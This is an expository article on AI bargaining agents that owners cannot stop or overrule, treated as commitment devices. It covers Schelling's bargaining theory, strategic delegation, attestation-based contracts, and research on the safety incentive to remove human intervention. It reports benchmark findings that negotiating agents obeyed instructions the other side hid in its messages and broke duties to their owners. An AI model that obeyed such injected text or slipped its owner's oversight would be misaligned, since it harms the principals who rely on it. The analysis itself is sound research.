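# Uninterruptible AI agents as commitment devices in bargaining

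## What is an uninterruptible bargaining agent, and why would anyone want one?

An uninterruptible bargaining agent is a negotiator that its principal, or owner, cannot stop, overrule or re-instruct until the negotiation ends. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for, and the party on the other side is the counterpart. The agent can be a human messenger, but most of the current interest is in AI agents, which are software systems that make, refuse and accept offers on someone's behalf. Bargaining theory, a field shared by economics and game theory, gives a reason why some owners might want such an agent, though most would regard being unable to step in as a defect. A negotiator who visibly cannot back down can sometimes force the counterpart to concede.

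Owners already give such agents considerable authority. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) observes that when firms authorise language-model agents to negotiate with suppliers, the agents' offers and acceptances directly fix the contract terms, including with suppliers too small for a firm to negotiate with one by one. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents in disputes and sales, a user gives an agent private information, a stake in the outcome, and authority to bind the user. Owners ordinarily keep the right to withdraw that authority. This makes the agent steerable, meaning that its owner can stop or redirect it at any time. The case for an uninterruptible agent begins with the observation that keeping this right can leave the owner worse off.

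### The house sale

Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) explains the basic terms using a house sale. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The £20,000 between them is the surplus, the total gain from a sale, and the price determines how they split it. Each may also have an outside option, a fallback if the talks fail. If another buyer has made Aruna a firm offer of £58,000, she has no reason to take £55,000 from Mohan.

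The two limits don't determine the price. The economist Schelling (1956) explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Any price between the limits is better for both sides than no sale, so at any such price at least one of them would have settled for less, and the other knows it. Schelling wrote that there is therefore "no resting place". Game theorists now say that the situation has many equilibria, because whichever of these prices both parties expect, neither gains by holding out for another. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, reviews what can settle expectations on one equilibrium, such as custom, history or a recognised authority. Schelling's essay looked instead at tactics by which one party picks the outcome, and the tactics that interested him all involved permanently giving up some freedom of choice.

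In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller can work out that if the price is held at $17,000, the buyer gains $3,000 by paying and nothing by walking away. More generally, Myerson points out that a threat is useful only for its influence on the other party's choice, so once that choice has been made there is usually no reason to carry out the threat.

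Schelling's solution is to make the statement true. The buyer makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Schelling gives no reservation price for the seller. If it is $12,000, the gains are as follows:

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
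| $14,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| $19,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |

The bet leaves the buyer no better off at any price and worse off at every price above $16,000. This gives him bargaining power because he now prefers no sale to paying more than $16,000, so the seller can either sell for at most $16,000 or keep the house.

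The forfeit must be large enough to deter the buyer from paying more than $16,000. If he pays a price *p* above that, he is left with 20,000 − *p* − *F*, where *F* is the forfeit. This is negative for every such price only if *F* is at least $4,000. With a forfeit of $3,000, he would still pay up to $17,000, and a seller who knew this would hold out for that price. Muthoo states the general principle that a negotiator has more bargaining power the more he stands to lose by going back on the position he has taken.

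A bolder buyer would bet on a limit just above $12,000 and take nearly the whole surplus, but he would also run a larger risk. If the seller has a second bidder at $13,000 and the buyer doesn't know it, the bet prevents a sale that both buyer and seller wanted. This outcome is called breakdown. Schelling counted it among the tactic's standing hazards, since a party can bind itself to a position beyond what the other can concede.

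The buyer has made a commitment, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is either impossible or costly. The bet makes going back costly, while an agent can make it impossible. A commitment is credible when others believe that the party making it will follow through.

### Sending someone who cannot give way

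Schelling saw two ways in which a bargaining agent can help its principal commit. One is for the principal to give the agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and to let the other side see this. Schelling imagines a buyer whose board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A messenger can serve the same purpose. If the bargaining has a time limit, and the principal has evidently put himself too far away to send new instructions before it expires, the messenger's offer is final. The messenger doesn't need to be stubborn or clever, because he has no authority to accept anything else and no way to get that authority in time.

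The decision is then entirely the counterpart's. Schelling called this the "last clear chance", a phrase from accident law. When one driver can no longer stop and a second driver realises it, the second has to yield.

His second way is to use an agent with its own incentives. A private motorist who threatens to sue over a minor collision is not very convincing, because a lawsuit would cost him more than it is worth. His insurance company is more convincing, because it has a reputation to protect in every later claim. Such an agent may be easy to reach, but it stands firm because conceding would harm it in a way that it would not harm its principal.

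The same logic can protect people from threats as well as help them extract concessions. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. Threatening the driver is pointless if he cannot comply. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work continually during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. The committee that gave him the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics credited him with showing that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options.

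### From the messenger to software

An AI agent could serve in either of these roles. A bargainer could use one as the messenger by giving it a limit that nobody can edit before a deadline, or as the insurer by hiring it from a supplier whose business depends on never conceding. Unlike the messenger, who could only deliver his offer and wait, an AI agent can answer questions, discuss delivery dates and trade one term against another without changing the price limit.

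*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers behavioural experiments on delegation, concludes that delegating to software seems to work as a form of commitment, because people who hand a game to an autonomous agent cannot change course during play and so cannot react in anger to what the other players do. It is less clear whether delegation makes people behave more fairly. In one set of bargaining experiments, people were fairer when they acted through a programmed agent, but other work in the review links delegation with selfishness and cheating.

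An agent can still make concessions when its owner cannot interrupt it. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without ever consulting their owners or asking them to approve a deal. In one negotiation over a folding bicycle, the seller's agent asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Both agents compromised, although neither owner could have intervened. Some owners had told their agents to bargain aggressively, but Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from this after accounting for the higher asking prices those owners had set. To commit its owner to a price, an agent needs a limit that it will not cross and that its owner cannot change.

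The experiment also produced a mild example of the downside when one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic said the arrangement did not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.

"Cannot step in" covers several powers, and an owner may give up some and keep others. In the house sale, the power to stop the agent lets the buyer end the talks. The power to overrule it lets him accept $17,000 after the agent has refused. The power to change its instructions lets him raise the limit and leave the agent to settle. The power to replace it lets him send a second agent with a higher limit, or deal with the seller in person. Overruling, re-instructing and replacing the agent all lead directly to a higher price. Stopping it does not by itself, because a buyer who can only halt his agent ends up without the house but has conceded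 nothing.

Existing designs already separate these powers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the user's role, from operator, who makes most of the decisions, to observer. The consultant, in the middle, may pause the agent and request changes but may have no means of taking over its work. The paper treats the choice of role as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. Limited intervention is becoming common for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, puts browser agents at levels 4 to 5, with limited room for users to intervene, and chat agents at levels 1 to 3. However, a user who can intervene but chooses not to has made no commitment.

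Surrendering control moves a counterpart only if the surrender is irreversible, visible and understood. Irreversibility is harder to arrange than it looks, since the seller might pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet, and an AI agent's owner might keep a private way to send it new instructions. Visibility matters because a limit that the seller does not know about gains the buyer nothing. Schelling called the device a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see it plainly. He also remarked that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it, and an AI counterpart that treated every final offer as an opening bid would present the same difficulty. Even a commitment that meets all three conditions fails if the seller has already sent a binding letter of their own.

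### The incentive to give up control

Hammond and colleagues turned this bargaining theory into a concern about AI safety. They warn that some commitments made through AI agents may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, and that this increases the incentive to delegate to such agents. In the house sale, an owner may keep an override to catch errors or deal with unforeseen events. But the owner could also use it to give in, which gives the counterpart a reason to hold out. A safeguard that makes the agent safer to deploy can therefore make its final offer less credible.

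A stark military example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leadership were incapacitated. Its largely automatic response made the threat of retaliation more believable but left little chance to call off a launch once something had triggered the system. The parallel with commerce is loose, since a firm that loses a sale can usually find another, but an uninterruptible bargaining agent likewise makes others take a threat or an offer seriously while leaving less room to correct a mistake.

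Hammond and colleagues did not regard the power to commit as bad in itself. For example, an AI system that could credibly bind itself to erase confidential information would be easier to trust than a person, who cannot forget at will. They noted in 2025 that agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread, but researchers have since begun to build them for cooperation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops contracts that language-model agents negotiate and execute themselves, and measures whether these help self-interested agents reach mutually beneficial deals. A mechanism that enforces an agent's promises could presumably also enforce its ultimatums.

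The idea that owners would compete for this ability is slightly older. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected many providers to offer different assistants, and thought this could lead to an "arms race" over the commitments assistants can make and carry out. In their example, Rita and Robert disagree about which restaurant to visit or which supplier to use, and the one whose assistant commits first gets the preferred choice. They argued that the most successful assistants, from the owner's point of view, would be those that commit "the *fastest* and the *hardest*". They made this forecast when the first general-purpose assistants had only recently appeared, and they assumed that the other party gives way.

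Gabriel and colleagues worry most about the arrangement's effect on the person who yields. Robert's options shrink, which they describe as a form of coercion, and over time he may trust Rita less without either of them seeing that the assistant is the cause. They think the harm is small if the two are friends choosing a restaurant, but potentially serious if they are elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care. Robert's one remedy in their account is to bypass the assistant altogether, which would do him little good if Rita had given up the power to overrule it.

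## Does the advantage survive if the owner can still change the agent's instructions?

Usually it does not. If an owner can freely change her agent's instructions and sees everything the agent sees, a counterpart who understands this will bargain as if he were facing the owner herself. Economists call using an agent to gain this kind of advantage strategic delegation, and since the late 1980s they have worked out how it is affected by renegotiation, in which the owner and agent revise their contract. The advantage survives only if something hinders renegotiation. Sometimes the obstacle is that the owner doesn't know what the other side has offered.

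### A game with two offers

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) show this with a small bargaining game in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*. Player 1, the counterpart, makes offer L or R. Player 2, the owner, then refuses it (l) or accepts it (r). Each cell lists the counterpart's payoff first.

| | Owner refuses (l) | Owner accepts (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart offers L | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
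| Counterpart offers R | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Without an agent, the owner accepts either offer, because 1 and 2 are both better than 0. The counterpart expects this, so he offers L, which gives him 2 and her 1. This is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out.

The game also has a Nash equilibrium that is better for the owner. Suppose she plans to refuse L and accept R, and the counterpart believes it. He then offers R, which gives him 1 and her 2, because he would get 0 if she refused L. Neither player can gain by changing plans alone. But if he offers L anyway, she has no reason to stick to her plan, because refusing would give her 0 instead of 1, though an agent might stick to it for her.

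### When nobody can change the contract

Suppose first that the owner hires an agent under a contract that the counterpart can read and nobody can alter. The agent earns a fee if it refuses L or accepts R, and nothing otherwise. The fee only has to match what the agent could earn elsewhere. The agent will therefore refuse L, and the counterpart, knowing this, offers R. The owner gets 2 minus the fee, and this is the game's only equilibrium outcome.

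Visible, fixed contracts are also powerful in much larger games. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) let the players on both sides hire agents under contracts that everyone knows. They proved that every Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse, can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium once agents play the game. These outcomes include lopsided divisions as well as even ones, so the theorem doesn't determine which side will benefit.

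In a more everyday version, a seller forbids an intermediary to go below a minimum price and pays a commission on anything above it. In Cai and Cont's *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (2000), the seller can gain substantially from this when the contract has commitment value, but she also loses some sales to buyers who won't pay her minimum.

### When the counterpart cannot see the contract

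If the contract is fixed but hidden, the counterpart knows that he faces an agent but can only guess at its instructions. Two outcomes are possible in the L/R game, and each depends on what he expects.

If the other party expects firm instructions, he offers R. The owner then gets 2 whether or not the instructions are firm, so she has no reason to soften them. If he expects pliable instructions, he offers L, and the owner gets nothing if she has secretly told her agent to refuse L, so she does better to let the agent accept. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the owner cannot bring about the better one just by writing a tougher contract, because he will never read it.

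Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, had already argued that hidden contracts cannot add to a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The L/R game fits this result, because both outcomes were Nash equilibria before anyone hired an agent. The hidden contract makes the owner's preferred outcome believable by giving someone a reason to carry out the refusal.

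*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) studies a version with higher stakes, in which an accepted low offer gives the counterpart $5 and the owner $1, and a high offer reverses the amounts. An agent with a weak contract accepts either offer, while one with a tough contract refuses the low offer, leaving the counterpart with nothing. The counterpart will therefore make the high offer only if he thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least 80%, since below that a low offer earns him more than $1 on average.

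Koçkesen and Ok think that hiring an agent may be enough to persuade the counterpart that the owner has told the agent to hold out. An owner who meant to accept $1 could do that herself and save the agent's fee. This argument is reasonable for the agents in their model, whose only function is to make the owner's decisions for her. It is much weaker for AI agents, which firms mostly use to save staff time, so a supplier negotiating with one learns very little about the limit in its instructions.

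Hidden commitments also become harder to sustain once the parties are unsure of each other's costs. *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade* (Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap, 2026) considers a buyer who makes a seller a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, and the seller doesn't know the buyer's value for the item. Beforehand, the seller signs a contract to pay a third party a royalty that varies with the sale price. The seller's best contract penalises her for accepting low prices and pays her for accepting high ones, which leads the buyer to offer more. If cost and value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this contract doubles the seller's expected profit, from 1/24 to 1/12.

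All of that depends on the buyer seeing the contract. Basford and colleagues conclude that a buyer who can't see it must assume that it imposes no royalties. A seller whose cost is just below the price on offer will turn down a profitable sale because of the royalty, so she and the third party would do better to drop it secretly. In the L/R game, by contrast, the agent never actually has to refuse, so the owner loses nothing by keeping the firm instruction.

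### When owner and agent can rewrite the contract

In the next case, the owner and her agent can change the contract after the counterpart has made his offer. The contract is still complete, meaning that the agent's pay can depend on both players' moves, and the owner and agent can both see those moves.

Suppose the counterpart offers L. Under the original contract the agent will refuse, and the owner and agent will have nothing to share from the game. If the agent accepts, they will have 1 to share. They can both gain from a new contract that pays the agent slightly more for accepting than it would have earned for refusing and leaves the rest to the owner, so they sign it. The counterpart offers L because he knows they will do this, and the owner ends up with 1, the same as if she had not hired an agent.

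Letting the counterpart read the original contract makes no difference. He can see its instruction to refuse L, but he can also see that a different contract will be in force when the agent decides. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, found the same problem when an established firm signs a contract with its workers to deter a potential rival. If the firm and its workers have the same information and can revise the contract after the rival arrives, the contract will not deter the rival.

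Basford and colleagues reach this conclusion for their royalty contracts too. If the seller and the third party can renegotiate after the buyer has named his price, they will drop the royalties, and a buyer who expects this will make the same offer he would have made without the contract. They say the seller then loses the advantage entirely. That may overstate the loss, because the third party in their model cannot see the seller's cost. A seller who could easily afford the royalty would ask for the same relief as one who could not, and the third party might turn both down.

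The counterpart can also start the renegotiation himself. Schelling noticed this flaw in his own example of the house buyer who bets a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. At that price the buyer forfeits nothing, so the third party is better off accepting even a small payment. Once the bet is cancelled, the buyer is again willing to pay up to $20,000.

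Schelling concluded that a contract of this kind mostly moves the negotiation to somebody else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede. The buyer could improve his chances by betting with many people, so that the seller would spend more on rounding them up than he could hope to gain. Schelling also imagined institutions that would specialise in holding such contracts. Their success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, and no single seller could pay them enough to give it up.

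### When the owner does not know what the offer was

The fourth case changes only what the owner observes. She and her agent can still renegotiate, but she sees only whether the agent accepted or refused, not which offer the counterpart made. The contract is now incomplete because payments can depend on the agent's choice but not on the offer that prompted it.

Gerratana and Koçkesen show that the owner can get 2 here after all. Under their contract, the agent collects the owner's payoff from the game and pays the owner a fixed 2 if it accepts an offer and 0.5 if it refuses. For simplicity, they assume the agent could earn nothing elsewhere, so it will take any contract on which it expects to break even.

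| Counterpart's offer | Agent's result if it accepts | Agent's result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| R | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

The agent loses less by refusing L than by accepting it, and it breaks even by accepting R. The counterpart therefore offers R, the agent accepts, and the owner receives 2.

If the counterpart offers L, the owner and the agent could both gain by renegotiating. If the owner agreed to take 0.75 for an acceptance, the agent would get 0.25 instead of losing 0.5, and she would get 0.75 instead of 0.5. But she has only the agent's word that the offer was L. An agent offered R would want the same concession, because it would then keep 1.25 after paying her 0.75. She suspects this has happened and refuses to take less than 2. The agent would pay at most 1.5 for permission to accept L, so they never agree, and the agent refuses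 L as intended under the original contract.

The owner's ignorance protects her here from her own willingness to give in. The equilibrium assumes that she suspects the agent, though she could arguably just as well believe it. The result still holds when Gerratana and Koçkesen allow her to suspect only those agents that would not lose by asking. However, ignorance doesn't guarantee her the better outcome, because there is also an equilibrium in which the counterpart offers L and the agent accepts. In a longer version of the game, where the counterpart can offer any whole number up to some maximum, any of those offers can be the equilibrium, a result that they credit to Katz.

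The owner's ignorance of the counterpart's move doesn't help her in every game, either. Gerratana and Koçkesen change the payoffs so that both players want to match but disagree about which choice to match on. The counterpart prefers that both go left, which gives the counterpart 2 and the owner 1. The owner prefers that both go right, which reverses those payoffs, and a mismatch gives both nothing. She would like an agent that always goes right, and to get one she has to charge it 2 for going right and at least 3 for going left. If the counterpart goes left anyway, the agent can offer her a flat 2.5 whichever way it goes. She can accept without knowing the counterpart's move, because 2.5 is more than the 2 she expects under the old contract. The agent also gains, since its loss falls from 2 to 1.5. The counterpart goes left because it foresees this renegotiation.

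In the bargaining game, the agent asked the owner to accept less than she expected, based on an explanation she couldn't check. In the matching game, it can offer her more.

### Other obstacles to renegotiation

Private information can have a similar effect when it concerns something other than the counterpart's move. In Dewatripont's model, if the firm or its workers know something the other does not, they may be unable to agree on cutting output after the rival arrives, so the threat to overproduce survives. Dewatripont points out that such gaps usually make contracting parties worse off, but can make them better off when the contract is meant to influence an outsider.

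A public promise can still have force even if the parties can revise it in secret. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study two principals who each act through an agent with private information. Each principal announces a contract publicly but can always renegotiate it secretly. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen's summary of the paper, whether the announcement keeps any force depends on whether one side doing more of something makes the other want to do more or less of it, and whether it helps or harms the other side.

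Delay can also be an obstacle to changing the agent's instructions. In Bester and Sákovics's *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, a seller can bargain with a buyer directly or through an intermediary, who can break off the talks and return to her for new terms. Because this takes time, the seller keeps some of the benefit of delegating, and she always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough.

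*Credible Delegation* (Corts and Neher, 2003) shows that a principal can commit herself, even through contracts that are hidden or open to renegotiation, by delegating decisions to several agent firms with separate owners. Each firm has to consider that she might renegotiate with the others, which limits the contracts it will accept. The paper also shows that neither several firms under one owner nor a single independent firm would be enough.

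### Stop buttons and the power to concede

An AI agent's owner may have no contract with it to renegotiate, but being able to step in after the counterpart has made his offer can undermine the commitment just as renegotiation would. If her agent refuses L, she gains 1 by overruling it, so her promise not to intervene is no more believable than her original threat to refuse L herself.

The counterpart may try a low offer without being certain that the owner will overrule her agent's refusal. Let *q* be the probability he assigns to her doing so. Offering L is then worth 2*q* to him and offering R is worth 1, so he will offer L if *q* is above one half. With Koçkesen and Ok's payoffs, the low offer is worth 5*q*, so he will try it if *q* is above one in five. The threshold falls as his gain from her giving way rises. An owner who overrules her agent one time in three would therefore keep her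 advantage in the first game and lose it in the second.

So far, stepping in has meant accepting the offer. If the owner instead has a button that only halts the agent, pressing it after the counterpart offers L leaves both with nothing, the same result as if the agent had refused. Pressing it after he offers R would lower her payoff by 2. The counterpart therefore gains nothing by making her want to press it, and his best move is still to offer R. In this game, an owner can keep the power to stop her agent without losing bargaining power.

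This only works if stopping the agent ends the talks, so that the owner cannot then answer the counterpart herself or start a second copy with a softer limit. Because software is easy to restart, what she can do after pressing the button should matter more to the counterpart than the button itself. To keep her advantage, she would have to give up the power to reopen the same negotiation for as long as the deal matters to her, and show the counterpart that she had done so.

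Suppose that stopping the agent frees the owner to take another deal worth *x* to her. If *x* is more than 1, she would refuse L herself and doesn't need a firm agent. If *x* is less than 1, stopping is still worse for her than accepting L would be, but she can't accept L, and the counterpart still gets nothing. A better alternative therefore reduces her loss if the negotiation fails without giving him any reason to hold out.

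A stop button does not let the owner rescue a good deal. If another bidder went above the limit set by Schelling's house buyer but stayed below what the house was worth to the buyer, only the power to raise the limit would help, and the seller would exploit that same power.

### How software differs from a hired agent

These models assume an agent with its own interests, which must be paid enough to take the job and follows its instructions because the contract rewards it for doing so. Software needs neither incentive, so an agent that holds firm is cheaper to arrange. In Koçkesen and Ok's game, delegation is worthwhile only if the agent's outside earnings and the cost of hiring it total less than $4, the difference between a low offer and a high one. That condition will rarely rule out using an AI agent.

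A firm agent is also easier to undo when the owner runs the software herself, because she can rewrite its instructions without asking anyone, whereas renegotiating a contract requires both parties to prefer the new terms. The third case, in which the advantage disappears, therefore understates her difficulty, since she doesn't have to share the gain from conceding. Basford and colleagues make a related point about companies that buy their suppliers. Merging can be counterproductive because it removes the separate party to whom the company was bound. An owner who fully controls her agent is in much the same position.

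The owner could restore the second party by letting the company that supplies the agent control its instructions. That brings back Schelling's problem, because the counterpart could offer the supplier something to release her, and she could ask for the release herself. A supplier with thousands of clients might refuse both on principle, like the institutions Schelling imagined, but one anxious to keep a large customer might agree to release her.

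The protection that comes from the owner's ignorance is also harder to preserve with an AI agent. Gerratana and Koçkesen think it natural that a principal cannot see everything her agent sees, because that would require constant and perfect monitoring of the negotiation. Software makes such monitoring easy. An AI agent can keep a full record of every offer, and many owners will want one for reasons unrelated to bargaining. An owner with a reliable transcript knows whether the counterpart offered L, which puts her back in the third case. She could arrange not to receive the transcript until the talks were over, but the counterpart could still send her a copy of his offer directly, whereas in the model he has no way to reach her.

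Delay is also less of an obstacle. A human intermediary who breaks off talks to consult a client may lose days, while an owner can change an AI agent's price limit from her phone in seconds. Some delay will remain where the organisation itself is slow, as when a purchasing manager needs a committee's approval to raise the limit.

Katz's paper suggests a more promising source of firmness: terms that a principal adopts purely to manage her agent. Katz doubted that hidden contracts could commit anyone under ideal conditions, but he expected those conditions usually to fail, and showed that such terms may then commit the agent against outsiders as a side effect. The nearest equivalent for AI is a control that a firm adopts because it fears its own agent's mistakes, such as a spending cap that only the finance department can lift. A supplier has some reason to believe in such a cap even if he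 can't inspect it, because he can see why the firm would want it even if it weren't bargaining with him. But he has less reason to believe that the finance department would refuse to lift it for a good enough deal.

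## How could the other side know that the agent cannot be stopped?

An owner's claim that her agent cannot be stopped is weak evidence. If counterparts concede to agents that nobody can overrule, every owner gains by claiming to have one, including an owner who can change her agent's price limit from her phone. A counterpart should therefore be persuaded only by evidence that is harder to produce for an owner who can still control her agent.

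The counterpart has to check four things: which program is running, whether it will refuse the offers its owner says it will refuse, whether anyone can override it, and whether its agreement binds the owner. If the agreement doesn't bind her, she can cancel the deal after he has met the agent's price. An override could be an administrator's password, a more lenient second copy of the agent, or an understanding with the company that supplies it. This is the hardest of the four to check, because he needs proof that no override exists.

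*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists four kinds of commitment device: reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware. Hardware gives the most direct evidence about which program is running.

### Checking the program through the chip

Some processors support remote attestation, in which the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key the manufacturer installed. The counterpart compares it with the fingerprint of the owner's published code. If the two match, he knows that the chip is running that code. He doesn't yet know whether the code does what the owner says, or whether she is running something else on another machine.

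*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a fuller commitment scheme based on attestation. Two parties write their agreement as a formal contract, with clauses that must hold at all times. The agent runs inside an "Airlock", an isolated environment whose software is open to inspection. Before signing, both parties use attestation to confirm that the right version is running. The agent can act on the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls, and for each action it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

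In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent can commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee. The agency receives it once the agent proves that the bookings and visa are in place, and the family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, it cannot prove that the hotel qualifies, so the booking is not sent, and the family doesn't need to work out why the agent wanted that hotel.

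An owner can also use such a contract to bind her own agent, which is the case that matters for bargaining. Schelling's house buyer could include a clause that his agent never commits more than $16,000. The agent could discuss moving dates and change tactics freely, but the contract would block any higher payment, whatever the seller said. The seller wouldn't need to understand the agent's neural network, because Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for any agent, even a malicious one.

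The proof depends on assumptions that somebody has to vouch for, including that the Airlock's software works and that the contract correctly describes what each tool does. The chip's signature is also only as reliable as the manufacturer's key and the chip's resistance to tampering, and an owner who keeps the machine on her own premises has the motive and the opportunity to tamper. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check what runs rather than who runs it. But they also describe an independent host, and a sceptical seller would do better to insist on one.

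The contract's wording can also leave gaps. A travel contract, for example, might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. In the house sale, a cap on the price of the house would not stop the agent from paying another $3,000 for the curtains, and a seller who noticed this would hold out for the extra $3,000.

The largest gap in the scheme is that the buyer can still act for himself. The scheme controls only the agent and whatever the parties place in the Airlock's custody, so the buyer could visit the seller and write a cheque for $17,000. To rule that out, he would also have to put his money out of his own reach.

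### Locking up the money

One way to do this is with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that holds funds and releases them under fixed rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with outsiders, recommends that agents use smart contracts to make enforceable promises. Schelling's buyer could lock the $5,000 forfeit in a smart contract instead of making his bet. The seller could inspect the balance and the rule, and check that the buyer had not kept a key that would let him change the rule.

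The seller should also ask where the forfeited money goes. If the buyer secretly controls the receiving account, the forfeit costs him nothing. If the money goes to a real third party, the seller can buy that party off, as with the original bet. A contract that destroys the money avoids both problems because nobody receives it.

Getting accurate information about the sale into the contract is harder. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a smart contract can enforce only what happens on a blockchain, whereas most houses are sold through ordinary banks and registries. Somebody therefore has to report the price, and if the buyer pays $17,000, he and the seller both gain by reporting $16,000. Locked funds are more convincing when the payment itself has to go through the contract.

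The buyer could instead hand his purchase money, or the passwords that control his agent, to an independent company with orders to return nothing before a deadline. This arrangement shows that he cannot step in alone, but the company might still agree to help him, which is the renegotiation problem again.

A company with a long record of refusing such requests would be easier to believe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reputation systems, among other controls, but warns that they depend on persistent identity, since an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. Overrides are also hard to spot in a record. If an agent refuses $17,000 in the morning and accepts it in the afternoon, outsiders cannot tell whether its owner intervened or the agent was always going to concede. The record is informative only if the owner published the agent's limit beforehand,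 where later counterparts can look it up.

The same framework recommends that owners be required to approve irreversible or high-value commitments, and that contracts for such commitments allow a cancellation period. These rules let an owner reject a deal her agent has made, but they do not by themselves let her accept an offer it has refused. A counterpart might therefore believe that the agent will hold its price and still worry that the owner will undo the deal.

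### Reading the agent itself

The counterpart could also try to judge the agent directly. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways advanced AI systems might make credible commitments to one another. She prefers approaches that can express many kinds of commitment, work for many kinds of AI, and take fewer resources than the deals they make possible are worth. None of the approaches she considers clearly meets all three criteria.

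| Approach | Why others might believe the commitment | Leskelä's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | They can inspect the system's code and goals | Large neural networks may stay as opaque as brains |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system, which the parties build together, verifies intentions | It may cost more than the extra trade is worth |
| Network of trust | Two systems that cannot read each other both trust a third | It depends on which systems happen to understand each other |
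| Automatic device | The mechanism is simple enough to understand from outside | It is too crude for complex agreements and copes badly with surprises |
| Delegation | The agent's own goals give it a reason to stand firm | The agent may be as hard to read as its owner |
| Repeated dealing | Breaking a promise costs future business | A party may keep small promises until a large one is worth breaking |

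Most bargaining agents today run on large neural networks, so the doubt about transparent design is the most relevant one. Leskelä points out that the nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet humans, with their much larger brains, still mostly don't understand its wiring diagram after years of work. She adds that explaining a system's decisions is different from predicting what it will do in a particular negotiation, especially if it has a reason to mislead. The system might also have changed something in its surroundings before anyone inspected it. Better tools for reading networks would help with understanding and predicting the agent, but they would not reveal changes outside it. They would also miss an override that the owner kept somewhere else, even if she revealed every detail of the agent itself.

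Some owners could publish the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The counterpart could then run a copy and see how it responds to different offers. This would be useful evidence, but he could also use the copy to search for an argument that makes the agent concede.

Even if the other side knows exactly which model is running, it can't be sure that the model will follow its owner's instructions. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, tested 17 models with downloadable weights. Each model had to respect a simulated owner's limit and rules about when to ask permission. Depending on the model, the agent reached the right outcome without breaching its duties in 6% to 75% of cases. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty to the owner.

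In the result most damaging to a commitment, the models obeyed instructions that the other side had hidden in its messages, such as to accept the current offer, in 5% to 57% of cases. An owner who cannot overrule such an agent has handed some control to her counterpart. Liu tested open models, mostly with reasoning turned off, so the strongest commercial models might well do better. Even so, a counterpart has more reason to trust a price limit that sits outside the network, as in the Airlock, than a network's tendency to hold firm.

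### What the agent's own promise is worth

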